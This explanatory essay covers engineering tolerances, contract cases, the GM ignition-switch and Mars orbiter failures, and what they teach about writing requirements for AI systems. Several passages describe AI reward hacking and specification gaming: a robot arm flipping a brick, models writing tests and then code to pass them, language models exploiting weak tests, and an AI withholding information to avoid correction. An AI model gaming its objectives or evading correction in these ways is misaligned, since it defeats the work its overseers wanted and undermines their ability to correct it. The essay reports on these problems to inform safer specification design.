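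Five years after the reform, it was still hard to say with much confidence whether it had worked. The *Performance Requirements Study* (1999) examined the solicitations that the government had published during one week in June 1998. It found many anecdotes of efficient purchases that drew on contractors' initiative, though fewer for small contracts. Too little time had passed to judge most of the solicitations it examined in depth. These findings weakly support the reform and are not evidence that it failed.

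The memorandum told the services to cut back direct testing and inspection and rely more on contractors' process controls. But a buyer who no longer specifies the method has more need to test the result, and functions are often slow to test. A single 2,000-hour run takes 83 days. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the pumps would last that long, the buyer would have to run 59 of them without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking a dimension with a gauge takes seconds, which is one reason buyers keep returning to dimensions.

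A performance specification can also have a cutoff as abrupt as any limit on a drawing. A pump that leaks after 1,990 hours fails, while one that leaks after 2,010 passes. Under Taguchi's idea, the buyer would pay for each pump according to how many hours it ran before leaking.

### A score that never stops rising

An AI system could try to minimize the loss function. A spacer 0.01 mm from the target costs $0.50, and one 0.001 mm away costs half a cent, so a system with no other instruction would keep grinding and measuring long after any customer had stopped caring. A factory owner stops much sooner, because another pass on the grinder costs more than the 49.5 cents it might save.

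The same limit works on an AI system only if its score includes every cost of continuing. Machine time and electricity are easy to include, but damage to another job on the same bench is easier to forget. Taguchi's definition of quality doesn't cover such damage because it counts only losses after the product leaves the factory. A requirement for an AI workshop would also have to include costs that arise during the work.

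Characteristics such as strength, where more is always better, make the problem worse. For these, Taguchi's loss is k/y² and the ideal value is infinite. Maghsoodloo and colleagues give an example of cables that must withstand at least 1,400 pounds per square inch, with a loss of $5,000 for a cable that only just does. Samples from two suppliers all pass, but the average loss is $3,855 per cable for one and $2,701 for the other. This difference is useful because inspection would rate the suppliers equal. But the formula also assigns a loss of $1,568 to a cable that withstands 2,500 pounds per square inch, far above the requirement. An engineer choosing between suppliers can ignore that loss, but an AI system told to reduce it to zero would never finish.

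A loss function is also only an approximation, and the argument for squaring the deviation holds only near the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes several ways in which a proxy stops tracking what people want when a system selects hard for it. These tend to appear one after another as optimisation grows stronger. The last, deliberate manipulation of the measure, may not appear at all while the system is weak. A trial with a weak system may therefore reveal little about how a stronger one would treat the same loss function.

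A tolerance zone treats every result inside it as equally good, but it doesn't limit the effort a system puts into making sure the result is inside. Because results are uncertain, a system that scores 1 for a conforming spacer and 0 for any other will choose a plan with a 99.99% chance of success over one with 99.9%. To improve its chances, it could always measure again, buy a better instrument or make a thousand spacers and keep the best.

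### Being content with good enough

A satisficing system accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold, such as a 95% chance of producing a conforming spacer. Ordinary machining, with a 97% chance, would qualify. Commandeering every machine in the building, with a 99.99% chance, would also qualify, and the rule gives the system no reason to prefer the modest plan over the extreme one.

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that if an agent with a threshold to reach can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach it. His reason is that an agent that always takes the best option will on average achieve at least as much as one that sometimes settles for less. One commenter gave the example of a contestant who needs to average nine paperclips and faces a coin toss. She gets eight if she loses. If she wins, she is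 offered nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. Always accepting nine would give her an average of 8.5, below her threshold, but if she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten and average nine.

Other commenters replied that an agent already above its threshold gains nothing by changing, and that much depends on what the threshold applies to. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. It yields ten on average, so it is good enough if the threshold is an average of nine. If instead no paperclip after the ninth counts, the plan is worth almost nothing. Armstrong answered that an agent with such a cap is a maximiser of a different quantity. The replies weaken the claim in his title, but a satisficer is still dangerous if its rule permits extreme means, even if it doesn't prefer them.

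Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing actions that makes extreme ways of reaching a goal unlikely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people broadly trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

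Suppose machinists have 1,000 equally common ways to bore a hole. One of them scores best because it is fast, but it wrecks a $20,000 machine.

| Rule | Methods in the draw | Chance of wrecking the machine | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a machinist at random | 1,000 | 0.1% | $20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | $200 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | $2,000 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | $20,000 |

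A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected damage is the sum of each action's probability times the damage it would do, so it can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q either. This holds even if nobody knows which action is harmful. The bound also partly answers Armstrong, because hardly any machinist would respond to a drawing by building a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

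Under this rule, a tighter tolerance can weaken the limit on damage. If one ordinary method in ten holds the tolerance, q = 0.1 is enough to be sure of a good part. If only one in a thousand does, q has to fall to 0.001, and the bound on damage rises from ten times the human level to a thousand times. A tolerance tighter than the function needs would therefore raise the bound without making the part more useful. The method fails entirely for the two identical strawberries, because no ordinary human action produces them and even the top-ranked actions would fail.

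MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend entirely on the trusted distribution and do badly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a job needs ten clamps, and a machinist in a hurry leaves any given clamp loose one time in ten. One loose clamp is harmless, but ten together let the part fly out. If the slips are independent, a machinist leaves all ten loose once in ten billion jobs. A quantilizer that chose each step separately from the fastest 10% would do so every time. Choosing a plan for the whole job at once restores the bound, but a long job has so many possible plans that ranking them may be impractical.

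Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it would restrict all of a system's planning, useful or not, and so is expected to reduce performance significantly. The paper is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. It describes work by Farquhar and colleagues in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and uses an overseer's approval of each step instead. This prevented language-model agents from learning reward hacks that take several steps, for instance in a task where the model writes software tests and then the code to pass them. In a workshop, the overseer would have to judge each cut and each clamp before the part was finished, which would remove some of the freedom over method that a performance specification gives the maker.

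## The view that written requirements need judgement and purpose to complete them

Some questions about a part arise only after it is made. A drawing may forbid "visible scratches" on a polished cover, but an inspector may then find a faint line that shows only in certain light. The designer could add a viewing distance, a brightness and a time limit, but two inspectors with different eyesight might still disagree, and the next cover might have a dull patch instead of a scratch. People who hold the third view support writing such details down, but they argue that somebody still has to apply each new rule, and that even a clear rule can lead to a result nobody wanted. They think a requirement should state its purpose and name someone who can decide the cases it leaves open.

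### Scratches, first parts and review boards

For scratches and finish, maker and buyer often agree on a limit sample, a physical piece showing the worst defect the buyer will accept. The inspector holds each cover beside it under the same lamp and passes the cover if it looks no worse. It is easier to agree on a comparison than on what "visible" means, but the inspector must still decide whether a short, deep scratch is worse than the long, shallow one on the sample. Samples also fade and get scratched, so a careful factory keeps a master copy and replaces the working one.

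In first-article inspection, someone checks the first piece from the production process against every requirement before the maker runs a full batch. This catches misreadings of the drawing, such as measuring a hole's position from the wrong edge, before they are repeated in a thousand plates. The buyer may also notice a problem the drawing didn't rule out, such as an edge sharp enough to cut whoever handles the part. But tools wear, so a good first piece doesn't show that later ones will be good.

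When a finished part fails inspection, many factories send it to a material review board, a small group that usually includes a design engineer and someone responsible for quality. The board can scrap the part, send it back for rework or grant a concession, which is recorded permission to use an item that does not conform. Suppose a shaft for the 30 mm hole measures 29.985 mm, 0.005 mm over its limit. The board finds that the hole intended for this shaft measures 30.012 mm, which would leave a gap of 0.027 mm. The design needs only 0.020 mm, so the board grants a concession for that shaft in that hole. The shaft is not interchangeable, because a hole of 30.000 mm would leave a gap of only 0.015 mm, so the record has to stay with the machine. The drawing doesn't change, although a long run of concessions on one dimension may mean that its tolerance is too tight.

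### Staves, pipes and a swimming pool

In November 1929 Arcos, an English company that sold Russian goods, agreed to supply Ronaasen & Son with wooden staves for cement barrels. The contracts gave a range for the staves' width but only a single figure, half an inch (12.7 mm), for their thickness. An umpire measured them in July 1931. None was too thin, but only about 5% were half an inch thick. Of the 28-inch staves, 85.3% were up to a sixteenth of an inch too thick, another 9.4% up to an eighth, and another 1% up to a quarter. The staves had swollen during nine months in the rain, so they had been closer to half an inch thick when shipped. The umpire found them fit for barrels and ruled for the seller.

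The House of Lords, in *Ronaasen & Son v. Arcos Ltd* (1933), agreed with the lower courts that the buyer could reject the staves. Lord Atkin wrote, "A ton does not mean about a ton, or a yard about a yard." A seller who wanted a margin had to ask for one. The buyer could reject the staves even though they would make good barrels, because a buyer may change his mind and use the wood for something else. Ronaasen, the buyer, had already tried and failed to refuse the shipment for being late, and the price of wood had fallen, according to *Arcos v Ranaason* on E-Law Resources, a site for law students. According to the same page, the law has since changed for non-consumer sales, and a mismatch with the description no longer automatically gives the buyer this right. Lord Atkin made an exception for "microscopic" deviations that business people ignore, so even under this strict rule someone has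 to decide which deviations are microscopic.

New York's highest court had been more lenient in 1921. Goldberg (2015) examined the trial record in *Rethinking Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*. Kent, a lawyer, had a mansion built for about $77,000 under a contract that called for Reading pipe. The builder accidentally installed a lot of pipe from other makers. Replacing it would have meant tearing down large parts of the house, so the builder refused, and Kent withheld the last $3,483.46. The builder offered evidence that the other pipe had the same price, weight, wall thickness and durability.

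The court ordered Kent to pay by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that for a trivial and innocent defect, the owner could recover the difference in value, which here was little or nothing, but not the cost of replacement. Kent asked the court to rehear the case because the contract required the builder to replace defective work. The New York Court of Appeals replied in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) that the promise remained valid but the remedy for breaking it was limited to damages.

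A builder who had switched the pipe on purpose would have had no such protection. The dissenting judge thought the builder's carelessness was equivalent to doing so, and quoted an 1858 decision that an owner who orders a plain Doric column need not accept a more elegant Corinthian one. The contract also treated any named brand as a standard of quality and required the builder to apply to the architect in writing to use another brand. Goldberg thinks this clause offered an easier way to reach the same result, because if the other pipe met the standard, the builder's only breach was failing to get approval.

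*Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995) concerned a homeowner's swimming pool. Forsyth's contract required it to be 7 feet 6 inches deep at its deepest point. The builders made it only 6 feet 9 inches deep there, and 6 feet where people would dive. The trial judge found that the pool was safe for diving and worth no less than a deeper one. Rebuilding it would cost £21,560, and the judge wasn't satisfied that Forsyth meant to do it. He awarded £2,500 for loss of amenity. The Court of Appeal raised this to the full cost of rebuilding, and the House of Lords restored the original award.

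Lord Mustill held that the court could award something other than the cost of rebuilding or the fall in market value. The right measure was the loss the owner had truly suffered, including the loss of a preference the market ignored. If the court ignored that preference, a builder could disregard any instruction that didn't affect the resale price. This reasoning addresses a weakness in Taguchi's loss function, which is hard to apply when the only harm is one person's disappointment. The court still had to put a figure on the loss, and Lord Mustill accepted that people could reasonably differ about the amount.

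### Foundations and a sewer

In those three cases the maker departed from the contract's specifications, but sometimes a product fails even though the maker followed them. MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg in the Solway Firth for the energy company E.ON. The contract required MT Højgaard to follow J101, an international design standard, and to produce a design that would ensure a lifetime of twenty years.

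J101's value for the height of irregularities on rolled steel was wrong by a factor of about ten, according to *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON*, an account by the law firm Hill Dickinson. The contractor therefore overestimated the load that the grouted joints could carry. Estates Gazette reported that the contract's certifying authority evaluated and approved the design. The work was complete by February 2009. In 2010 the joints began to fail, and the upper sections slipped down the piles.

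The dispute was about who should pay €26.25 million for the repairs. The High Court held the contractor liable, but the Court of Appeal decided that E.ON should pay. In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the contractor liable. The technical requirements set only a minimum, and the contractor had to identify where the design needed to be more rigorous. The court said that a contractor who promises a result and also agrees to a design that cannot achieve it generally takes the risk. It did not decide whether E.ON had been promised foundations that would last twenty years or only a design that could be expected to make them last that long, because these foundations met neither description.

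A century earlier, an American contractor named Spearin did better after following a faulty plan. He agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A 6-foot sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans prescribed the size, material and position of a replacement section. Spearin built the section exactly as prescribed. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had forced the water back, and none of the plans showed the dam. Spearin refused to continue until the government either made the site safe or accepted responsibility. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the government cancelled the contract.

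In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $141,180.86 to the contractor. By prescribing the sewer in detail, the government had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Clauses telling the contractor to examine the site and check the plans did not transfer the risk to him. He might have borne that risk if the contract had left out the sewer's relocation. A US federal appeals court restated the rule in 2025, according to the case database Go Syfert.

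The two courts applied different countries' law, but the cases differ mainly in what each contractor had promised. Spearin had promised to build a particular sewer, while MT Højgaard had promised a design with a twenty-year life. Someone who gives an AI system both a method and a result should therefore state which takes priority if they conflict, and whether the system must stop when it finds a conflict.

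### Two shafts under three rules

The cases contain three rules for deciding how much weight to give a written requirement: enforce its exact wording, follow its purpose, or match the remedy to the harm. Suppose a buyer receives two pump shafts, one that is oversized but runs well and another that is within its limits but leaks.

| Rule | Shaft of 29.985 mm, runs well | Shaft of 29.970 mm, leaks |
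|---|---|---|
| The letter binds | Buyer may refuse it | Buyer must pay for it |
| The purpose governs | Buyer must accept it | Maker must put it right |
| The remedy fits the harm | Buyer pays, less any real loss | Maker owes the cost of the leak, if the leak is a breach |

None of the five decisions supports the purpose rule for the oversized shaft. The umpire in the staves case applied something like it, and the courts overruled him. Purpose did prevail in the wind farm case, but the contract stated that purpose, and it added to the contractor's duties instead of excusing a departure from them. The New York court excused a departure only because it was innocent.

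An AI system that reads "Reading pipe", judges another brand to be as good and installs it has made the substitution on purpose. The legal record offers no support for doing that, however sound the system's judgement of the pipe. There is better support for judgement by someone other than the maker, such as an architect who approves a substitute beforehand or a court that assesses the harm afterwards. The remedy rule also assumes that the maker can pay and that money can repair the harm. An AI system has no money, so only the company that runs it can be disciplined under that rule.

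### Incomplete contracts for machines

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one. A buyer and seller may agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but neither means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop.

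The paper lists several reasons why contracts have gaps. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some facts are impossible to describe precisely or prove to a court. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a third party decide once more is known. A factory's review board is one such third party. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so the paper treats misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

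Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions from the same sources, but they don't demonstrate such a system. They also point out that an AI system may act against people once its stated reward differs from what they want, for example by withholding information that would lead them to correct the reward. This can happen even though, in principle, an AI system should be easier to align than an employee because its only interests are the ones its designers give it.

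Another way to fill the gaps is to learn the goal from people's reactions. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe how developers do this with language models. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives the outputs scores r₁ and r₂, and assumes that people prefer the first with probability

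exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made, and then train the language model to get high scores. They could apply the same procedure to polished covers. If two covers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The system might then learn to produce a finish that buyers like but can't describe.

Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference affects the formula. Comparisons alone can therefore show which cover is better, but not whether either is good enough. A limit sample could supply that threshold. If people compare it with the other covers, it gets a score too, and the system can reject any cover that scores lower.

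Stanczak and colleagues are wary of relying on learned scores because the scores reflect people's values only in the situations that designers or raters supplied, and may fail in new ones. A model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because longer answers score higher. Raters are expensive and disagree with each other, and a system can deceive them, as the robot claw did. The position paper deliberately gives no technical design. It proposes treating vague goals partly as an opportunity for the people affected to help decide what the goals should mean.

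A system that meets an unfamiliar case can also ask before acting. Suppose asking costs $40 in engineer's time and machine downtime, while a wrong guess ruins a $2,000 casting. If an answer would always prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 40/2,000, or 2%. This works only if the system can roughly estimate its chance of being wrong. If it estimates a 10% risk as 1%, it will go ahead without asking. The question also has to reach someone with the authority to answer it, since Spearin asked promptly and clearly but still waited fifteen months.

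### What a specification for AI would contain

Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, accepts that nobody can fully specify some tasks. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, he says a specification for such a task should list the measures for evaluating the system, the acceptable values of each measure, their relative importance, and the facts about the system's use that justify those choices. If the system learns from data, the specification should include the data too.

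Berry's example is a program that looks for stop signs in 1,000 images, of which 200 contain one. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them contain a stop sign. Its recall, the share of the correct images that it finds, is 190/200 = 95%. Its precision, the share of the returned images that are correct, is 190/400 = 47.5%. If people are using the program to collect training pictures, the low precision is tolerable, because they can check 400 images faster than 1,000. The same program would be dangerous in a self-driving car, because nobody has time to check its output and every false alarm could make the car brake in front of other traffic. Recall and precision are the same in both settings, so the specification has to describe the setting.

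Berry suggests using what human experts achieve at the same task as the standard, and guesses that they would score about 99% on stop signs. By that standard, 95% recall is too low even for collecting pictures, unless people find the missing signs some other way. The standard can't be applied to a task that no human can do, such as making the two identical strawberries.

Berry borrows a formula from the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson: D, S ⊢ R. D stands for assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for what people want. If D is true, meeting S should be enough to bring about R. Only observation can show whether D is true. MT Højgaard's design relied on a false assumption about the roughness of the steel, and the plans for Spearin's sewer showed a clear channel where there was a dam. In both cases the court had to decide who should pay for the false assumption.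 A specification for an AI workshop could list its assumptions and who must check each one.

Berry holds that even a full list of requirements doesn't lead to a simple yes or no. If a system narrowly misses one threshold and beats all the others, an engineer has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Slow, inconsistent and hard to audit

The usual objection is that such decisions take too long and depend on who makes them. The court cases support this. Jacob & Youngs waited almost seven years for the final payment. Forsyth's award went from £2,500 to £21,560 and back, and each appeal in the wind farm case reversed the previous decision. Goldberg reports a related argument by the contract scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott that vague standards such as "good faith" give builders little guidance and encourage some to break a contract to extract better terms.

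Goldberg replies that the construction industry has chosen a vague standard for itself. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard form, an owner may accept nonconforming work, and the price then falls by an "appropriate and equitable" amount. Under a stricter rule, an owner who wants to avoid paying could search the house for trivial defects. The delays in the reported cases are also longer than is typical. Lord Bridge, in the House of Lords, suspected that English law had no clear authority on disputes like Forsyth's because people normally have the sense to settle them. At Robin Rigg, the parties agreed to start the repairs at once and argue about the bill afterwards.

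A factory can also measure how inconsistent its judges are. Berry lists agreement between an AI system and human raters as one possible measure, but raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If two inspectors each pass 90% of covers at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the inspectors agree on 91% of the covers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A factory that gets such a result can improve its limit samples or retrain its inspectors.

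Auditing is harder because the reason an AI system records for a decision may not be what produced it. A concession record can show the measured value, the requirement, the reason for the decision, who made it and which parts it covers, and an engineer can later check how those parts performed. An AI system could fill in the same form in seconds, but the form wouldn't show whether the stated reason was the real one. Using a second AI system as the reviewer would make the process fast and perhaps consistent, but both systems might make the same mistake. The Robin Rigg foundations failed despite approval by a certifying authority. An independent reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same source as the design, such as a load test on one of the joints.

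## Requirements that were too loose or wrong

The foundations at Robin Rigg followed the design standard named in the contract and failed anyway. The first question that divides the three views is whether meeting a written requirement delivers the function. After a failure, people often say that the requirement was too loose, which can mean that the limit was too wide, that it applied to the wrong quantity, or that it was sound but somebody let a bad part through. Any of these could happen to the pump shaft that has to turn in a 30 mm hole.

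| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit too wide | The drawing allows a shaft of 30.010 mm, which jams in a 30.000 mm hole | Lower the limit |
| Wrong quantity limited | The drawing limits the distance between opposite points, and a lobed shaft wears out its seal | Limit roundness |
| Sound limit not enforced | The drawing allows 29.980 mm, and the inspector passes 29.995 mm | Measure the shaft and reject it |

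Tightening a limit reliably helps only when the limit was too wide. Halving the tolerance on diameter does little to keep out lobed shafts, and an inspector who ignores a limit of 29.980 mm will presumably also ignore one of 29.970 mm.

### An ignition switch below its limit

General Motors (GM) used the same ignition switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A spring-loaded plunger held the key in the "run" position. If the key slipped to "accessory" while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash.

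The relevant requirement was the torque, or twist, needed to turn the key from run to accessory. GM's slides on a possible recall, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), give it as 20 ± 5 newton-centimetres (N-cm), a range of 15 to 25. One newton-centimetre is roughly the twist from a 100-gram weight hung one centimetre from the axis. It isn't clear that anyone chose these limits with airbags in mind. The Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014) reports that one aim of the design was the way the key felt to the driver.

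In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested samples of the switch, and every set fell below the specification, Fortune (2014) reported. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, a Delphi engineer told GM that the torque was as low as 9.5 N-cm, and that a fix might crack the rotors, wear out the detent early and impair the electrical functions. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, replied that if more torque would destroy the switch, Delphi should do nothing. He then approved the switch, although he had specified the lower limit on torque himself. GM's internal investigation found "no question" that he knew the switch fell short, Automotive News Europe reported in *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

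Complaints soon followed. In October 2004 GM closed a complaint about a key that turned too easily, using the code for "part met requirements", although Delphi's tests had shown that it had not. In February 2005 GM told dealers that low torque could let drivers switch off the ignition by accident, and that customers should remove unessential items from their key chains. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the internal investigation, found that neither of the two "best solutions" engineers proposed that March changed the switch.

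In April 2006 a version of the switch with a taller plunger and a longer spring passed its validation tests. DeGiorgio approved the change but kept the old part number. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that for years investigators couldn't understand why crash data differed so much between older and newer cars whose switches were supposedly identical. GM learned the reason in 2013 from a lawsuit over a young woman's death in a Cobalt. Her family's investigator had taken two switches apart and compared them, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). GM took another ten months to recall the car.

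McSwain Engineering (2014), an outside firm, also measured an early switch and a new replacement part. Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs* includes the figures Delphi gave Congress for the original and redesigned switches.

| Switch | Torque (N-cm) | Within 15 to 25? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in Delphi's report, 2002 | 9.5 | No | Electronic Design |
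| 2005 model year | 9.24 | No | McSwain Engineering |
| Most redesigned switches | 15 or less | At the limit or below it | Gardner Business Media |
| New replacement part | 17.57 | Yes | McSwain Engineering |

GM's slides list 23 reports of front airbags that did not deploy in cars from the 2005 to 2007 model years, five of them fatal. One case had no recorder data. In the others, the recorders showed the key in the accessory or off position 14 times and in the run position eight times, so the switch may not explain every failure. Estimates of the total harm vary. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) reported 13 deaths and 31 crashes, and GM later acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. IBTimes UK's *General Motors to pay $900m fine over faulty ignition switches* reported at least 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

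The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, fined GM $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days (NHTSA consent order, 2014). GM also agreed to pay $900 million to settle the criminal case. GM's slides had estimated that replacing the switch in 709,741 cars would cost $37.7 million, or about $53 a car.

This was mainly a failure to enforce a sound limit. Raising the lower limit from 15 to 18 N-cm would probably have changed nothing, because DeGiorgio had already approved a switch more than a third below 15. The 15 N-cm limit may even have been somewhat cautious. Most redesigned switches still measured 15 N-cm or less, yet GM's slides show no airbag failures attributed to the switch in 2008 to 2010 Cobalts. That is weak evidence, because those cars had spent fewer years on the road and some had a different key.

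Something has to turn the switch, and GM suspected the driver's knee, a heavy key ring or both. In tests in NHTSA's recall file (2014), no key turned by itself during panic stops or fast railway crossings, even with the plunger and spring removed. Suppose a 150-gram key ring hangs 2 cm to one side of the axis. At rest it applies about 3 N-cm, and a jolt of four times gravity raises this to 12 N-cm, enough to turn the early switch but not one that resists 15 N-cm. If the ring hangs only 0.5 cm from the axis, the same jolt applies 3 N-cm. In August 2009, GM changed the key's slot to a hole, which kept the ring from sliding to one side. A limit on the load from the key would therefore have been a useful second requirement, though enforcing the first would have prevented much of the trouble.

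The case is awkward for people who want makers to use their judgement, because DeGiorgio did use his. He weighed the torque against the switch's electrical performance, a trade-off like those a review board makes. But he recorded no concession that later investigators could find. As late as 2005, the engineers investigating the Cobalt did not know that turning the key to accessory disabled the airbags. They treated the stalls as a nuisance and debated whether a fix was worth the money. A note beside the limit explaining its purpose might have helped, but only if its writer had known about the airbags.

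### A file in the wrong units

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 after a similar failure, this time in a requirement for data passed between two teams. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and fired small thrusters to keep them from spinning too fast. Each firing pushed the craft slightly off course. Software on the ground recorded the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by duration) in a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to predict the route.

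The interface specification required thruster impulse data in newton-seconds, but the file gave it in pound-seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing with an impulse of 10 newton-seconds would appear in the file as 2.25. The navigation software would treat that number as newton-seconds and miss 78% of the push. At the craft's launch mass of 629 kg, the firing would actually change its velocity by only 16 millimetres per second. But firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over the nine-month journey.

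The navigators planned to pass 226 km above Mars on the first approach. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The craft could survive down to 80 km. After the loss, they corrected the units and calculated that the craft had come within 57 km of the planet.

For the first four months, the navigators didn't use the file because it had so many format errors. Within about a week of starting to use it in April, they saw that something was wrong. The error was hard to measure from Earth because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight. The spacecraft's own software used metric units and regularly sent correct velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. They raised their concerns by e-mail instead of using the formal system for reporting problems.

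Like GM, the project had a sound requirement that it did not enforce. The investigation board found no evidence that anyone had tested the software end to end, and NASA (2009) later wrote that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification. A tighter tolerance on the route would not have helped, because the navigators would have checked it with the same wrong figures.

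If the project had required the ground file to agree with the spacecraft's own figures to within 10%, the file would have failed at the first comparison, even if nobody had thought about units. An AI system that plans a robot's movements and passes force values to a separate controller depends on the same kind of interface. Writing "newtons" in the specification is necessary, but someone also has to send a known force value through the whole system and measure what the robot does.

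### A robot that flipped the brick

In the best-known robot example, the requirement itself was wrong. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). Its controller was a neural network that learned this one task by trial and error.

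At first the researchers rewarded the arm only for a finished stack. It learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so they added rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it. The researchers assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

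While designing these rewards, the researchers once calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, which a blog post on specification gaming identifies as the bottom face (DeepMind, 2020). Turning the brick over lifted its bottom face, so the arm earned the reward without picking the brick up. In an online discussion with Koen and other readers, a co-author of the post added that the reward was fixed once the bottom face was above 3 cm. Lifting the brick higher therefore earned nothing extra, and flipping it was the easiest way to earn the reward.

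A threshold well above the height of a brick would have helped a little, because the arm could no longer have reached it by flipping a brick on the table. But the arm could still have earned the reward by holding the brick upside down, which is no use for stacking. The post suggests two further conditions for the finished stack, neither of which can be checked from the height of one face. The red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick.

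The researchers describe two other failures. In one, the arm held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it never let go, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The arm could earn rewards at each of 150 steps, so with 100 steps left, holding on would earn 25. If placing the brick took ten steps without reward, stacking it would earn 90. But an arm that had never stacked the brick would have experienced only the loss of 2.5 from letting go. Changing the height limit would not have solved this, because the fault was the gap between the two rewards.

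With better rewards and more varied starting positions, the final controller stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. In another version, the researchers started each attempt partway through a successful run, and the arm learned with only a reward for a finished stack. This gives some support to the case for specifying only the function. But the simulator could detect whether the bricks were stacked, whereas a workshop would need to inspect them.

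The controller was far simpler than current AI systems, but language models in 2026 still failed in a similar way, exploiting weak tests in on-screen tasks, as the invented summary showed. Robots can do the same if their instructions rely on weak tests. STeP's formulas for robot arms use conditions such as "grasped", and each condition needs a test. If an engineer defined "grasped" only by the height of one face, a flipped brick might pass.

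### Telling the faults apart

A maker can distinguish these faults by keeping measurements and tracking how the parts perform in use. Suppose 1,000 pump shafts pass inspection and 40 of the pumps leak within 2,000 hours. The maker measures those 40 shafts again. If most are outside the limits and wear can't explain it, the inspection failed. If most are within the limits, the maker compares them with the shafts from pumps that didn't leak.

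Suppose 200 of the 1,000 shafts were close to a limit. If 35 of the leaks came from those 200, their failure rate is 17.5%, against 0.6% for the other 800, and a narrower tolerance would probably help. If only eight came from them, both groups fail 4% of the time. Diameter then doesn't help predict which pumps will leak, and the maker should look at another quantity, such as roundness.

GM had part of this evidence by May 2012, when it measured the torque, or turning force, of switches from 44 cars in a salvage yard. But it would have needed the same measurements from cars in its crash reports, and the unchanged part number made it hard to tell which switches were new.

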